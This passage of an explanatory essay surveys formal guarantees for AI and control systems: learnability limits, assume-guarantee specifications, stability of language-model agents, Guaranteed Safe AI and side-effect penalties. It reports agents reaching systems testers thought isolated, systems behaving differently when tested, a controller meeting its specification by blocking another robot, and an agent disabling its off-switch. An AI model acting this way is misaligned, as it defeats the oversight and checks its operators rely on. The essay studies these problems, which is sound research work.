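For δ = 0.1, this is 161 presses if p is 0.01, about 16,100 if p is 0.0001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. No fixed N is enough for every p.

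Yang and colleagues generalise this to all goals expressible in temporal logic. They show that a goal is PAC-learnable in all environments with finitely many states if and only if there is a fixed number of steps after which one can always tell whether a run has achieved it. "Reach the desk within 1,000 steps" meets this condition, but "reach the desk eventually" and "never enter the stairwell" do not. Alur and colleagues independently proved that no PAC algorithm exists for reachability or safety goals that have no step limit.

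The button example also shows how a deadline helps, by making rare events either learnable or unimportant. Suppose the courier has 1,000 steps to get in and ε is 0.1. If p is below about 0.000105, even the best policy succeeds less than 10% of the time, so a wrong guess is still within ε of the best. If p is larger, about 15,300 training presses are enough to find the right button with the required confidence. Allowing ten times as many steps requires about ten times as many training presses.

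Other repairs require knowledge that the learner can't get from its observations. If we know that every possible transition has a probability of at least 0.001, the bound in the button example is 1,609 presses. Alur and colleagues also mention an algorithm for learners that know in advance which transitions are possible. Yang and colleagues describe a method that returns the best accuracy it can certify within a time limit, though this may be ε = 1, which guarantees nothing. They conjecture that relaxed versions of temporal logic similar to discounting are also learnable.

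How much this matters in practice depends on how often real environments resemble the example. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on two-button problems with p between 0.1 and 0.001, the algorithms needed more observations the smaller p was, so a user who doesn't know p can't tell when to stop. But Alur and colleagues point out that algorithms for temporal-logic goals often work well, and suggest that realistic environments have additional structure that makes learning possible. The theorems rule out a guarantee that covers all environments, but they don't show that learning usually fails, or that it's impossible to prove that a particular policy succeeds in a known environment.

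### What a model-free method still assumes

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, report a decisive shift since 2017 from model-based to model-free methods. They call a method model-free if it uses only data from interactions with the environment, not a model of it. This definition describes the algorithm's inputs, so the proof of a guarantee may still require facts about the environment.

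CALF's algorithm doesn't use the robot's equations of motion, and Yaremenko and colleagues call it model-free, but its theorem assumes a fallback policy that already reaches the goal. For the cart, u = −0.5x is such a policy only if b is between 0 and 4 and the motor's delay is short, so anyone who claims that this fallback works is also making a claim about the motor.

The claim requires less knowledge than a complete model, which is an advantage. A designer may have good reasons to believe that a slow walking gait always gets a robot to its destination without being able to model how its feet interact with gravel. Yaremenko and colleagues divide earlier work into methods that need no prior knowledge but give no guarantees and methods that give guarantees but need prior knowledge or a special derivation. They place CALF in the second group but claim that it avoids that group's limitations.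 CALF does not need a known Lyapunov function, but it still relies on prior knowledge in the form of the fallback.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Probabilistic Reachability and Safety Specifications* (Huh and Yang, 2020) also describes its method as model-free. Starting from a baseline policy, the method learns a region of states from which an agent can avoid an unsafe set with a required probability, and gradually expands that region while keeping the agent safe. The analysis assumes that every run ends in finite time and that every state where a run can end is in the safe region. Anyone applying the method to a robot that can get stuck halfway up a ramp has to justify the first assumption. The guarantee of safety during learning also requires the learned values to have no approximation error, which neural networks can't ensure.

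Testing also requires assumptions. If a designer tests a fallback policy in 300 randomly chosen runs in one building, the result applies to runs drawn the same way from that building. Extending it to another building requires assuming that the floors, doors and lighting there are similar enough. Kushwaha and Biron list approximation errors and such changes of distribution among the open problems for Lyapunov methods in reinforcement learning.

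A policy trained without a model may still contain one, since Richens and colleagues showed how to recover transition probabilities from sufficiently competent agents. But a recovered model describes the environment where the agent was competent and can be wrong elsewhere.

### From the simulator to the machine

Suppose a designer trains and certifies a policy in a simulator and then installs it on a robot. The theorem concerns the simulator, so for the guarantee to carry over to the robot, the designer needs a bound on how much the simulator differs from the real system.

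For a certificate, comparing single steps of the simulator and the real system is enough. In the simulator with b = 1 and no disturbance, V = |x| falls by 0.5|x| at each step. If b is really 0.7, the real cart's next position differs from the simulated one by 0.15|x|, so V still falls by 0.35|x|. The certificate remains valid if, at every state outside the goal set, the prediction error is smaller than the simulated fall in V by at least some fixed positive amount.

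An engineer can measure these errors in short trials instead of complete runs, but the trials have to resemble normal operation. For example, the motor that delivers 70% of each movement immediately and 30% a step later looks like a motor with no delay and b = 0.7 in one-step tests from a standstill. The late 30% shows up only when the engineer gives several commands in a row.

Hardware evidence for policies with goal-reaching guarantees is still limited. Malaniya and colleagues worked in simulation, as did Huh and Yang, whose tests include a simulated robot arm. The TurtleBot3 experiment described earlier is an exception. The robot's equations of motion are idealised and leave out uncertainty, so a successful run on a real floor is informative. But because Yaremenko and colleagues repeated the best runs on the robot, the experiment shows that the learned behaviour can still work on hardware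 without showing how often it does.

A simulator may also save little hardware testing if those tests are the only evidence that it is accurate. Suppose a policy always meets a 1,000-step deadline in a deterministic simulator. To support a 90% success rate on the robot, the designer has to show that the simulator and the robot differ in at most one step in 10,000. At 95% confidence, this takes about 30,000 steps on the robot with no relevant difference. Thirty complete runs of 1,000 steps take the same robot time, and if all of them succeed, they support a success rate of about 90% without any simulator. The simulator is more useful when the designer can bound the difference in advance from physical knowledge, such as a measured limit on the motor's delay.

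## Environments that cannot be listed in advance

A designer who is unsure of the value of b can measure it, or assume a range and prove the guarantee for every value in that range. Both methods require an equation that includes b. If the environment contains something the model has no variable for, the designer cannot set a range for it, and a proof that covers every modelled state may not apply to the real situation.

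### Situations without a state

Suppose the cart calculates its position by counting wheel turns. When it is at x = 5, a technician lifts it off the rail and lays it upside down on a bench. The cart no longer has a position on the line, so its distance d to the goal set is undefined, but the software still reports a value. The policy u = −0.5x keeps turning the wheels in the air, and the computed position goes from 5 to 2.5, 1.25, 0.625, 0.3125 and 0.156. After these five steps, the software logs an arrival. The computed V = |x| has halved at every step, as the certificate requires, so a monitor that checks V during operation would not raise an alarm.

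A wrong parameter would have been visible in the same log. With b = 0.7, the computed position would shrink by 35% per step instead of 50%, so an engineer could correct the model.

The proof still holds under some unforeseen events. If a child ties a balloon to the cart, the proof holds as long as the balloon's pull and all other disturbances together stay within the assumed bound on w. The bound limits the effects of disturbances, whatever their causes, so robust control can handle many events that nobody listed. The proof does not cover lifting the cart, because that changes what x means.

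The designer could add an "off the rail" state with a very large distance. But this would be a trap state, so the designer would have to assume that nobody lifts the cart. The new state would also cover only the one event that somebody thought of.

### Meeting a specification by breaking its assumption

With such an assumption A and a guarantee G, the specification takes the form "A implies G", often called an assume-guarantee specification. An agent that acts on its environment can sometimes make A false, although earlier examples treated A as depending only on the environment.

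Suppose a courier robot must deliver a parcel to a desk in a closed office. Its specification is "A implies G", where A is "staff keep opening the office door" and G is "the courier reaches the desk". If the courier parks against the door so nobody can open it, A is false and the courier meets its specification without reaching the desk. A training method that maximises the probability of meeting the specification could favour this. If waiting and driving in meets it with probability 0.95, and blocking the door meets it with probability 0.99, then blocking the door is the optimal policy.

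Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) report in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* that software for constructing controllers from specifications regularly produces such strategies. Their example is a grid with two rows and three columns. Walls separate the rows in the left and right columns, so a robot can change rows only in the middle column.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
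| Upper row | our robot's target | passage | other robot's target |
| Lower row | other robot's target and start | passage | our robot's target and start |

The robots take turns either staying put or moving one cell into a free cell. G requires our robot to visit both of its targets infinitely often. No strategy can ensure this if the other robot stays in the passage forever, so A is the assumption that the other robot visits both of its own targets infinitely often.

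The intended strategy is to wait until the other robot has reached the upper right, then go through the passage to the upper left, and to return the same way. A standard tool called slugs found a different strategy. Our robot waits until the other has moved to the upper row, then drives to the lower left and stays there forever, so the other robot can never return to its lower target. This makes A false, so "A implies G" is true even though our robot never visits the upper left.

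Replacing the implication with "A and G" would be too strict, since our robot can't force the other one to move. Majumdar and colleagues instead keep the implication and add a condition called non-conflictingness. After every finite sequence of moves that the strategy allows, the environment must still have some way to continue that fulfils its assumption. The intended strategy satisfies this condition, but parking in the lower left forever violates it. If the other robot fulfils its assumption whenever it can, both A and G hold. With the added condition, the worst-case computing time still grows with the square of the number of states, as it does for the ordinary method.

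Logs alone can't establish non-conflictingness. Suppose a log shows our robot in the lower left for a thousand turns while the other robot stays in the upper right. Our robot's strategy may be to leave as soon as the other robot approaches, or to stay there forever. Both strategies would produce this log, so an auditor has to examine the strategy itself.

The repair requires only that people *can* still fulfil the assumption, so a courier that forces everyone into a long detour may satisfy it. It also protects only the assumptions that the designer has written into the game. If the proof relies on an unstated assumption that the floor is dry, a courier that knocks over a water dispenser does not violate the repaired specification.

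### Language-model agents as control systems

A language-model agent uses a large language model to choose actions such as running code, calling other programs and sending messages, so it has many more ways to violate its designers' assumptions than a courier that only steers. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) describes such an agent's behaviour as a random policy over an open set of actions, with inputs that no test suite can enumerate. During evaluations in 2026, some agents reached external systems that their testers had assumed they were isolated from.

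Control theory can still describe part of what such an agent does. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, classify agents by what they have authority to change while they run. Each level includes the powers of those below it:

| Level | What the agent can change | Example for a courier |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing about its policy | It follows a fixed steering rule |
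| 2 | Its parameters and memory | It learns to brake earlier on a polished floor |
| 3 | Which controller or tool it uses | It switches from corridor driving to crowd driving |
| 4 | How its components fit together | It adds a route planner between its sensors and its steering |
| 5 | Its objectives and overall design | It decides to deliver another parcel first |

Most of the certificates described so far suit level 1, where the policy stays fixed. At higher levels, the proof must also cover how the agent itself changes.

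Eslami and Yu's first theorem covers adaptation (level 2) combined with switching (level 3). Each controller has its own function V, comparable to the squared distance from the goal, and the theorem uses four constants:

- γ is the rate at which V shrinks while the parameters stay fixed.
- ρ is the maximum speed at which the parameters change.
- L measures how strongly such changes can slow the decrease in V.
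- ν is the largest factor by which V can jump when the agent switches controllers.

While the agent adapts, V is certain to shrink only at the rate γ − Lρ. Every switch can undo some of that progress by multiplying V by ν. The system therefore converges if γ exceeds Lρ and the average time between switches is longer than

ln ν / (γ − Lρ)

In the paper's simulations, the estimated constants are γ = 0.609 per second, ν = 2.2 and L = 0.8. The agent has to wait an average of 1.3 seconds between switches without adaptation, 1.6 seconds with ρ = 0.15, and 3.8 seconds with ρ = 0.5. Once ρ exceeds 0.76, the theorem guarantees nothing, however rarely the agent switches. An agent that always picks the controller that looks best at the moment can therefore endanger stability by switching too often while its parameters are still changing.

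Hysteresis is one way to enforce the waiting time. The agent switches to one controller when a score rises above h and to the other when it falls below −h. If the score can change by at most M per second, at least 2h/M seconds pass between switches.

Delay uses up the same margin. In a second result, Eslami and Yu replace γ with γ − βτ, where τ is the total delay from sensing, reasoning and tool calls. They estimate β at 2.5, so a total delay of about a quarter of a second would leave no margin in the simulated system. A general theorem then adds all the effects together, including changes to the architecture and the objectives. Without those two, the remaining margin is

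γ − Lρ − βτ − (ln ν)/(time between switches)

A simulated run with a margin of +0.217 converged, and one with a margin of −4.662 diverged. In tests of switching without delay, the stability boundary was close to the predicted 1.3 seconds (the paper gives 1.2 in one place and 1.35 in another).

These simulations are weaker evidence than they appear. In their equations, the adapting parameter never affects the physical system, so adaptation can't have caused the divergence, even though it contributes most to the negative margin. The value of γ also leaves out the delayed part of the dynamics. With that part included, the slower controller's V can shrink at no more than about 0.2 per second, even with zero delay. The margin of the run that converged would then be about −0.19, so the theorem doesn't explain why it converged.

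The extension to level 5 has a more basic problem. Under this extension, the physical state, the parameters and the goal description all converge to fixed values, so the agent must eventually stop revising its goal. The assumptions also require V to be at least a positive multiple of the squared size of the whole state, including the goal description, and to shrink towards zero while that description stays fixed. Both can be true only if the goal description is zero from the start. The theorem about adaptation and switching avoids this conflict because its V measures only the physical state, but the general theorem, as stated, doesn't establish stability for an agent that revises its objectives.

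Eslami and Yu also leave out misunderstood instructions. They represent an instruction as its intended content plus an error for semantic ambiguity, but they set that error to zero and leave ambiguity to future work. If somebody tells a courier to take a parcel to "the front desk" in a building with two front desks, they assume the courier already knows which one is meant.

### Can a bound cover a misunderstanding?

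*Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, September 2026), a survey, keeps this error in the equations. It considers systems in which a language model adjusts targets or other settings every few seconds or minutes, while a fast conventional controller does the steering. It treats the language model's faults as familiar problems of control over a network. Slow answers act as delays, and confident but unfounded answers act as disturbances. A failed call resembles a lost message, after which the controller keeps its previous settings.

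The language model supplies the setting θ* + δ, where θ* is the ideal setting and δ is the error. Du and Chan assume a bound on the probability that δ exceeds any given size, and a limit on how strongly the controller's output reacts to its settings. A small δ then causes only a small disturbance, and input-to-state stability limits its effect. They call this a design template rather than a theorem because users must justify the assumptions for each application.

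Suppose a language model chooses the cart's target r and the cart follows u = −0.5(x − r). If the right target is zero and the model picks r = 0.2 metres, the cart settles there, which is still within the goal set |x| ≤ 0.25. If the model picks a desk 15 metres away, the stability analysis is still correct, and the cart converges to that desk just as reliably.

A designer can always bound δ by restricting r to the length of the rail, but that bound is wide enough to include every wrong desk. A useful bound has to limit how far the language model's choice can be from what the operator meant, and for many choices that distance has no clear meaning. For example, there is no natural scale for how large an error it is to delete a file instead of copying it.

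Du and Chan acknowledge that δ "is not yet a bounded disturbance". A language model can be confident when it is wrong, so its stated probabilities don't measure its error rate. They consider finding a bound the field's most important open theoretical problem, and note that almost no stability proofs exist for systems with a language model in the loop.

Conformal prediction is one candidate. It uses past examples to decide when a planner should ask for help instead of acting, and it can guarantee a chosen success rate without assuming a particular distribution of errors. However, standard versions require new tasks to resemble the past examples statistically, which is hard to justify in an open environment. Small risks per task also add up over many tasks, as they do over many steps when the guarantee covers single steps.

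The guarantees are strongest where nobody has to trust the language model's output. Du and Chan give the example of LLM4PLC, in which a language model writes code for industrial controllers and conventional tools verify it before use. RT-2, a model that issues a robot's actions directly, is at the other extreme and has essentially no formal guarantee. Systems with a runtime filter, which blocks or corrects dangerous commands, fall in between. A filter can keep the courier from hitting people whichever desk the language model has chosen, but it doesn't ensure that the model chose the right desk.

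### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues propose verification as a general approach to AI safety. Their family of methods, which they call Guaranteed Safe AI, has three components:

- A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* provides a proof, or at least a quantitative bound on the risk, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

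Dalrymple and colleagues base their case for this largely on the limits of testing. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. Tests can also mislead when a system detects them and behaves differently. They add that powerful AI is likely to create unprecedented situations, where results from familiar inputs may not hold.

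The last point also creates a difficulty for their own approach. They require the world model to include *all* potential future effects relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should over-approximate them, which means allowing for more possibilities than can occur. In an open environment, nobody can confirm that the model meets this requirement.

Nora Ammann, one of the paper's co-authors, argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a world model needn't be exact or complete as long as it is sound, meaning that every claim in it is true. For example, a model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can support a proof without predicting the exact value.

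This is a good answer for the balloon, whose pull may fit within a cautious bound, but it is less convincing for the technician. A sound model that allows for people lifting the cart has to allow the cart to leave the rail at any step, and then no policy can guarantee arrival. In the discussion below Ammann's essay, one critic who had attended the workshop where the original paper took shape doubts that sound models of this kind can support any non-trivial guarantee. Another asks how anyone could over-approximate human psychology, or specify that an AI system won't exploit it.

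Steve Omohundro, another co-author, defends a narrower design in the same discussion. An AI system may run any computation, but a gatekeeper lets its output affect the world only if a proof shows that the output meets a specification. His example is a machine that synthesises DNA. A biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the machine makes only those, so the gatekeeper doesn't need to predict which sequences are dangerous.

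The list replaces an open-ended question with one that a computer can answer. It also makes the machine less useful, because a scientist with a new and harmless sequence has to wait for the board. That loss may be acceptable for DNA synthesis, but it would be much greater for a general assistant, which users value partly because they can make requests that nobody anticipated.

Ammann also proposes monitoring the system during operation. If observations don't fit the world model, the AI system shuts down or hands over to a trustworthy backup. The guarantee holds only if the world model is accurate, and monitoring tests this, so monitoring is still useful despite the workshop critic's objection that a real guarantee would make it pointless. But the upside-down cart produces exactly the observations its model predicts, so a monitor that reads only the wheel counter would miss the problem. The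 backup also has to work in the situation that the model failed to describe.

The same critic called the approach "vaporware" because it had not been demonstrated, and complained that its advocates cite closed, well-understood domains when arguing that it is feasible but general AI systems when arguing that it is important. One reply was that the paper had been out for less than a year, which was too little time for the funded projects to deliver.

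### The programme changes course

Many of those projects belong to Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) and initially directed by Dalrymple. Its aim in 2024 was to demonstrate AI with mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries, and by doing so build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

Late in 2025, the programme cancelled its plan to fund specialised machine learning research and moved the £18 million set aside for it to tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general AI models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the required abilities anyway.

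By May 2026, Ammann had taken over as director. In the programme's revised thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann considers a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before and makes cybersecurity the first area of application. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a planned second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical systems will not go ahead, but existing projects will run to completion.

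The reasons given for the new focus are the speed of AI progress and the urgent need for better cyberdefence, not any failure of world models. Still, the new focus suits formal guarantees better. A program runs on a machine that people designed, so a model can describe its possible states far more completely than those of a public building. There is also a precedent from an earlier American programme, in which verified components such as the seL4 microkernel (the core of an operating system) withstood sustained attacks by test teams, including in a crewed helicopter.

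The programme is due to run until the end of 2027, and Ammann still hopes to extend the tools to energy, transport and medical devices. She expects AI to do much of the work of finding proofs, leaving people to check the specifications and assumptions. The programme therefore funds tools for finding hidden assumptions and counterexamples. For the cart, a useful tool would have to prompt somebody to ask what the wheel counter shows when the wheels aren't touching the rail.

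## What a stated goal leaves out

The cart's proof did not cover the technician's bench because the model had no variable for being off the rail. An agent can also do damage that its model does represent. The courier's designers may include every vase in the hall in its model, and the courier may still break three of them because the operator told it only where to take the parcel.

This is a form of what AI researchers call the frame problem, in which whoever states what should change must also state what should stay the same. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov et al., 2019) explains that people forget to state what should stay the same because it is already the case. For example, nobody thinks to ask for intact vases when the vases are already intact.

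### Five kinds of omission

| What is missing | What the courier may do | Where the designer could add it |
|---|---|---|
| A variable | Arrive with the parcel soaked | The goal set |
| Forbidden states | Hit a vase on the way | A forbidden set |
| A deadline | Arrive next month | A limit on the number of steps |
| Acceptable means | Slip through a security door behind an employee | Limits on actions, or a variable that records them |
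| Trade-offs | Wait an hour to avoid scratching a wall | A ranking or a utility function |

It is awkward to specify which means are acceptable when a specification is written in terms of states. A courier inside the secure area with the door closed may be in the same state whether somebody let it in or it slipped in. To tell the two apart, the designer has to add a variable that records how it entered. A single goal set can't express trade-offs at all, because every success in it counts equally.

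A missing variable has a simple formal consequence. Suppose the state has ten variables and the goal names three of them:

G = { s : (s₁, s₂, s₃) is in B }

where B is the set of acceptable values. Take any state in G and change s₄ to s₁₀ however you like. The new state is still in G, because the condition doesn't involve those variables. If each of the seven has ten possible values, every acceptable combination of the first three comes with ten million versions of everything else, all equally good by this goal.

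The goal also leaves the omitted variables unconstrained along the route. Under ordinary Euclidean distance, the nearest goal state can share the current values of s₄ to s₁₀, so d(t) depends only on the first three variables. If two runs agree on those three at every step, either both converge or neither does, even if one of them floods the building. Reaching the goal may require keeping some of the other seven within limits, since a courier with an empty battery never arrives, but that requirement can end on arrival.

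Malaniya and colleagues take the goal set as given and require it to be bounded in every variable, so their designer technically has to specify a range for the other seven variables too. But a bounded range can still allow every outcome, such as anything from no vases broken to all vases broken.

The designer could instead put the missing concerns into the reward, and the base policy would then learn to respect them. But Malaniya and colleagues warn that maximising return and reaching the goal set may conflict unless the reward also favours reaching the goal. Under their theorem, reaching the goal set takes priority in any such conflict, because the fallback eventually takes over and may ignore the reward.

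### Optimising a partial list

How much can an omission cost? Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, answer this for a simple model:

- The world has L attributes, and the operator always prefers more of each.
- The attributes compete for shared resources, so the agent can't raise all of them without limit.
- The agent receives a proxy, an objective that depends on fewer than L attributes and rises with each of them.
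- The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can get, or grows without limit.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy, and so improve its score.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The operator values the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four may add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the four values start at 1, 1, 7 and 7 and can't fall below zero. If the agent raises revenue and engagement together at the expense of the other two, the operator's total rises from 16 to a peak of 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to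 14.1, when diversity and well-being reach zero. An operator who checked the results while the total was still rising would conclude that the proxy worked.

The loss is limited here because the attributes can't go below zero. The main theorem covers unlimited losses and needs two conditions. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Also, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either infeasible or has utility below u. Under these conditions, optimising the proxy pushes the operator's utility down to u or below, however low u is.

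Two attributes that share a budget, x + y ≤ 10, are enough to see what the second condition does. Let the proxy be x alone:

- If utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), more of either attribute always helps, but by less and less. Utility is about −0.01 at (5, 5), −1 at (10, 0) and −148 at (15, −5), and it keeps falling.
- If utility is x + y, each unit taken from y costs exactly what the extra unit of x is worth. Utility stays at 10 however far the agent goes.

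The second case violates the condition, because the states with utility between u and 10 form an endless strip. So an incomplete objective isn't always disastrous, but it is when the operator cares less and less about further gains in what the proxy includes, which is true of most things people want, though not all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the second condition fails, an agent can push some incomplete proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to a fixed level.

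They propose two remedies. The first is to have the agent hold every omitted attribute at its current value, so that any gain in a suitably chosen proxy is an equal gain in utility. They admit that this is hard to do when the set of omitted attributes is large and unknown.

In the second remedy, the operator keeps revising the proxy. At the start of the recommender example, a small amount of resources adds seven times as much value when spent on revenue or engagement as on diversity or well-being. The proxy is therefore the right one until all four attributes are equal, and then the operator should stop the agent. This guarantees an improvement only if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the operator's reactions and doesn't waste resources. An agent that might destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue can do harm in any interval, however short, so the best worst-case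 choice is to switch it off at once. In the model, combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the theorem among works on a different precaution, which is to limit how strongly an agent optimises. A goal set might seem to impose such a limit.

### When the agent may stop

The theorem requires a proxy for which more is always better. It doesn't apply to a goal set because, as with the threshold bank balance, an agent told to bring x to at least 5 can stop once x reaches 5.

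But the agent doesn't have to stop at x = 5, because the goal set also accepts x = 10, whatever happens to y. A designer who wants a robust guarantee even has a reason to make the agent move further into the set, since a disturbance near the edge could push the state back out.

The following illustration, including its numbers, doesn't come from the literature. An agent splits ten units between x and y. The operator values the product x·y, but the stated goal is only x ≥ 5. If the guarantee must withstand a later loss from x, the agent has to set aside a margin:

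| Loss from x that the guarantee must withstand | Smallest sufficient split (x, y) | Value before any loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (5, 5) | 25 |
| 2 | (7, 3) | 21 |
| 5 | (10, 0) | 0 |

With a margin of m, the value is (5 + m)(5 − m) = 25 − m². A margin of 1 lowers the value only from 25 to 24, but a margin of 5 lowers it to 0, so demanding more robustness reduces the value that the goal omits. All three splits satisfy the specification, and the last one is the safest by that standard.

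The operator also wants protection against losses, but less than the full margin. If a loss of 2 is certain, the value to the operator is (x − 2)·y, which is highest at (6, 4), where it is 16, compared with 15 at (7, 3). If a loss of 5 is certain, the best split is (7.5, 2.5), with a value of 6.25, compared with 0 at (10, 0). In both cases the operator would rather miss the stated goal than keep the full margin.

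If the goal also requires y ≥ 3, the agent can still withstand a loss of 2, but no split withstands a loss of 5. The designer then finds that the specification can't be met and has to ask the operator which part to relax. Without y in the goal, the proof succeeds and nobody has a reason to ask. A courier with a strict deadline could gain a similar margin by keeping the lift on its own floor all morning.

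### Penalties for side effects

Since operators can't list everything, some researchers add a default to the objective: avoid changing what the task doesn't require you to change. The agent then maximises

task reward − β × (deviation from a baseline state)

where β sets the weight of the penalty. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure the deviation by the options that the agent destroys. Let R(x; y) be how easily the agent can get from state x to state y, with 1 for certain arrival and 0 for no chance. Discounting can lower R for states that take longer to reach. The relative reachability penalty in state s, compared with a baseline s′, is the average loss over all states z:

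d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max( R(s′; z) − R(s; z), 0 )

Suppose a room contains ten vases, each intact or broken, which makes 1,024 combinations. While all are intact, every combination is reachable. Breaking one vase makes half of them permanently unreachable, so without discounting the penalty is 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25. This is better than a penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, which would be the same for one vase as for ten. But each vase adds half as much as the one before, so the tenth adds only about 0.001. An operator is unlikely to value the tenth vase 512 times less than the first.

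The choice of baseline turned out to matter as much as the measure. Krakovna and colleagues tested three in small grid worlds:

| Baseline | Behaviour it can encourage |
|---|---|
| The starting state | Taking a sushi dish off a conveyor belt so that a diner can't eat it |
| The state if the agent had never acted | Saving a vase from falling off a belt, collecting the reward, then putting the vase back so that it breaks |
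| The state if the agent had skipped only its latest action | Neither of these |

With the stepwise inaction baseline, relative reachability came close to the best possible performance in all three main test environments. But for a car on a winding road, doing nothing means crashing, so this baseline gives no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. The exact method also compares all pairs of states, which is impractical beyond grid worlds. Krakovna and colleagues tuned β separately for each environment using a performance score that reflects the designer's true preferences, and an operator who has left those preferences out of the goal has no such score.

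Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace reachable states with achievable rewards. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which may be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the best long-run total of auxiliary reward i after action a, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The agent maximises

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

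The idea is that breaking expensive equipment changes how well the agent could achieve many goals, probably including the one the operator failed to state. Five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effects in the grid worlds.

Because the formula uses an absolute value, it penalises the agent for gaining abilities as well as for losing them. An agent that disables its off-switch loses no options, so a penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage it. AUP passed all five tests in a comparison, while a version that penalised only losses disabled the switch. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) nevertheless returns to penalising only negative changes, so its penalty gives an agent no reason to leave the switch alone.

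AUP passed the switch test only with a model that looked several steps ahead. The version without a model failed because its penalty for disabling the switch was too small. Suppose the agent can disable the switch at either of two steps, and an auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step the agent stays on. With a discount factor of 0.996, staying on forever is worth 250. If the agent does nothing at the first step, it can still disable the switch at the second, so inaction is worth 249. The penalty for disabling the switch immediately is therefore 1 instead of 250.

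A default meant to fill gaps in the goal can also stop the agent from reaching it, which is more troubling for a designer who wants a goal-reaching guarantee. In these tests, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which the agent cannot earn auxiliary reward. The penalty term is then exactly λ, so the net reward for reaching the goal is 1 − λ. If λ is above 1, the agent never goes there.

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, a game with large, changing patterns of cells, and judged that both methods needed more research before they could handle it. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then applied AUP to it with a single auxiliary reward, produced by a network that compresses what the agent sees into one number. They measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed green cells, which the task reward ignored, and compared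 AUP with PPO without a penalty:

| Task | Side effects relative to PPO | Reward relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns among more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns near cells that appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About equal |

These are substantial reductions for a method that received no information about green cells. But the remaining side effects were far from zero, and the reductions varied so much that an operator couldn't predict the benefit for a new task. In the second and fourth tasks, a crude penalty on every changed cell led to fewer side effects than AUP, though it earned less reward. Where cells appeared at random, the crude penalty usually left the agent with no reward. AUP's weight also had to be chosen carefully, because the agent became more cautious at 0.5 and stopped moving entirely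 at higher settings.

Both measures register a change only if it affects what the agent could do later. A courier that opens a letter, reads it and reseals it may leave all its later options unchanged. Neither measure can register the fall of the person on crutches if the model has no variable for it. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) concludes that existing impact measures suit only fairly simple environments, such as grid worlds, because the measures require an observable state. SafeLife is a partial counterexample because it has billions of states and its agent sees only part of the grid, but it is still a game with fixed rules.

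### Side effects of language-model agents

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) reports that researchers have studied the side effects of language-model agents mostly in evaluation, and less in training. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents received requests for favours, some of which were traps that could harm an absent team. Penalising harmful favours reduced the rate of harm among the trap favours from 43.9% to 24.1%. It also reduced the share of favours agents granted from 77.5% to 70.5%, and the requesters' success rate fell by the same seven points. The penalty's designers knew whom to protect, which made their task easier than designing a default for unstated concerns.

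The paper also tests an automatic check that reports errors caused by earlier edits. The results suggest that this feedback can help agents keep granting favours while carrying them out more safely. For an operator, this is the more attractive approach if a program can detect the harm.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, address the choice of λ. They replace AUP's auxiliary rewards with scores from several overseers, such as smaller models, and adjust the weight during operation:

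λ(t+1) = λ(t) + η × (loss(t) − α)

The loss is between 0 and 1, α is the acceptable average loss, and η is the step size. If α is 0.05 and each violation counts as a loss of 1, one violation raises λ by as much as 19 safe actions lower it. If a large enough λ makes the agent fall back on a safe baseline action, the long-run average loss is at most α, even if situations arise in an adversarial order. This removes the guesswork about λ, but somebody still has to define the loss and notice each violation, and an operator who left the vases out of the goal may also leave them out of the loss.

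### Inferring preferences from the initial state

Shah and colleagues instead use the condition of a place when a robot arrives as a source of information. People have usually lived or worked there already, so its condition partly reflects their preferences.

Suppose Alice has crossed a room with a vase in it ten times, and someone who didn't care about the vase would have had a 50% chance of breaking it on each crossing. If Alice doesn't care about the vase, the probability that it survived all ten crossings is 1 in 1,024, whereas if she does care, its survival is almost certain. An intact vase is therefore strong evidence that she wants it intact.

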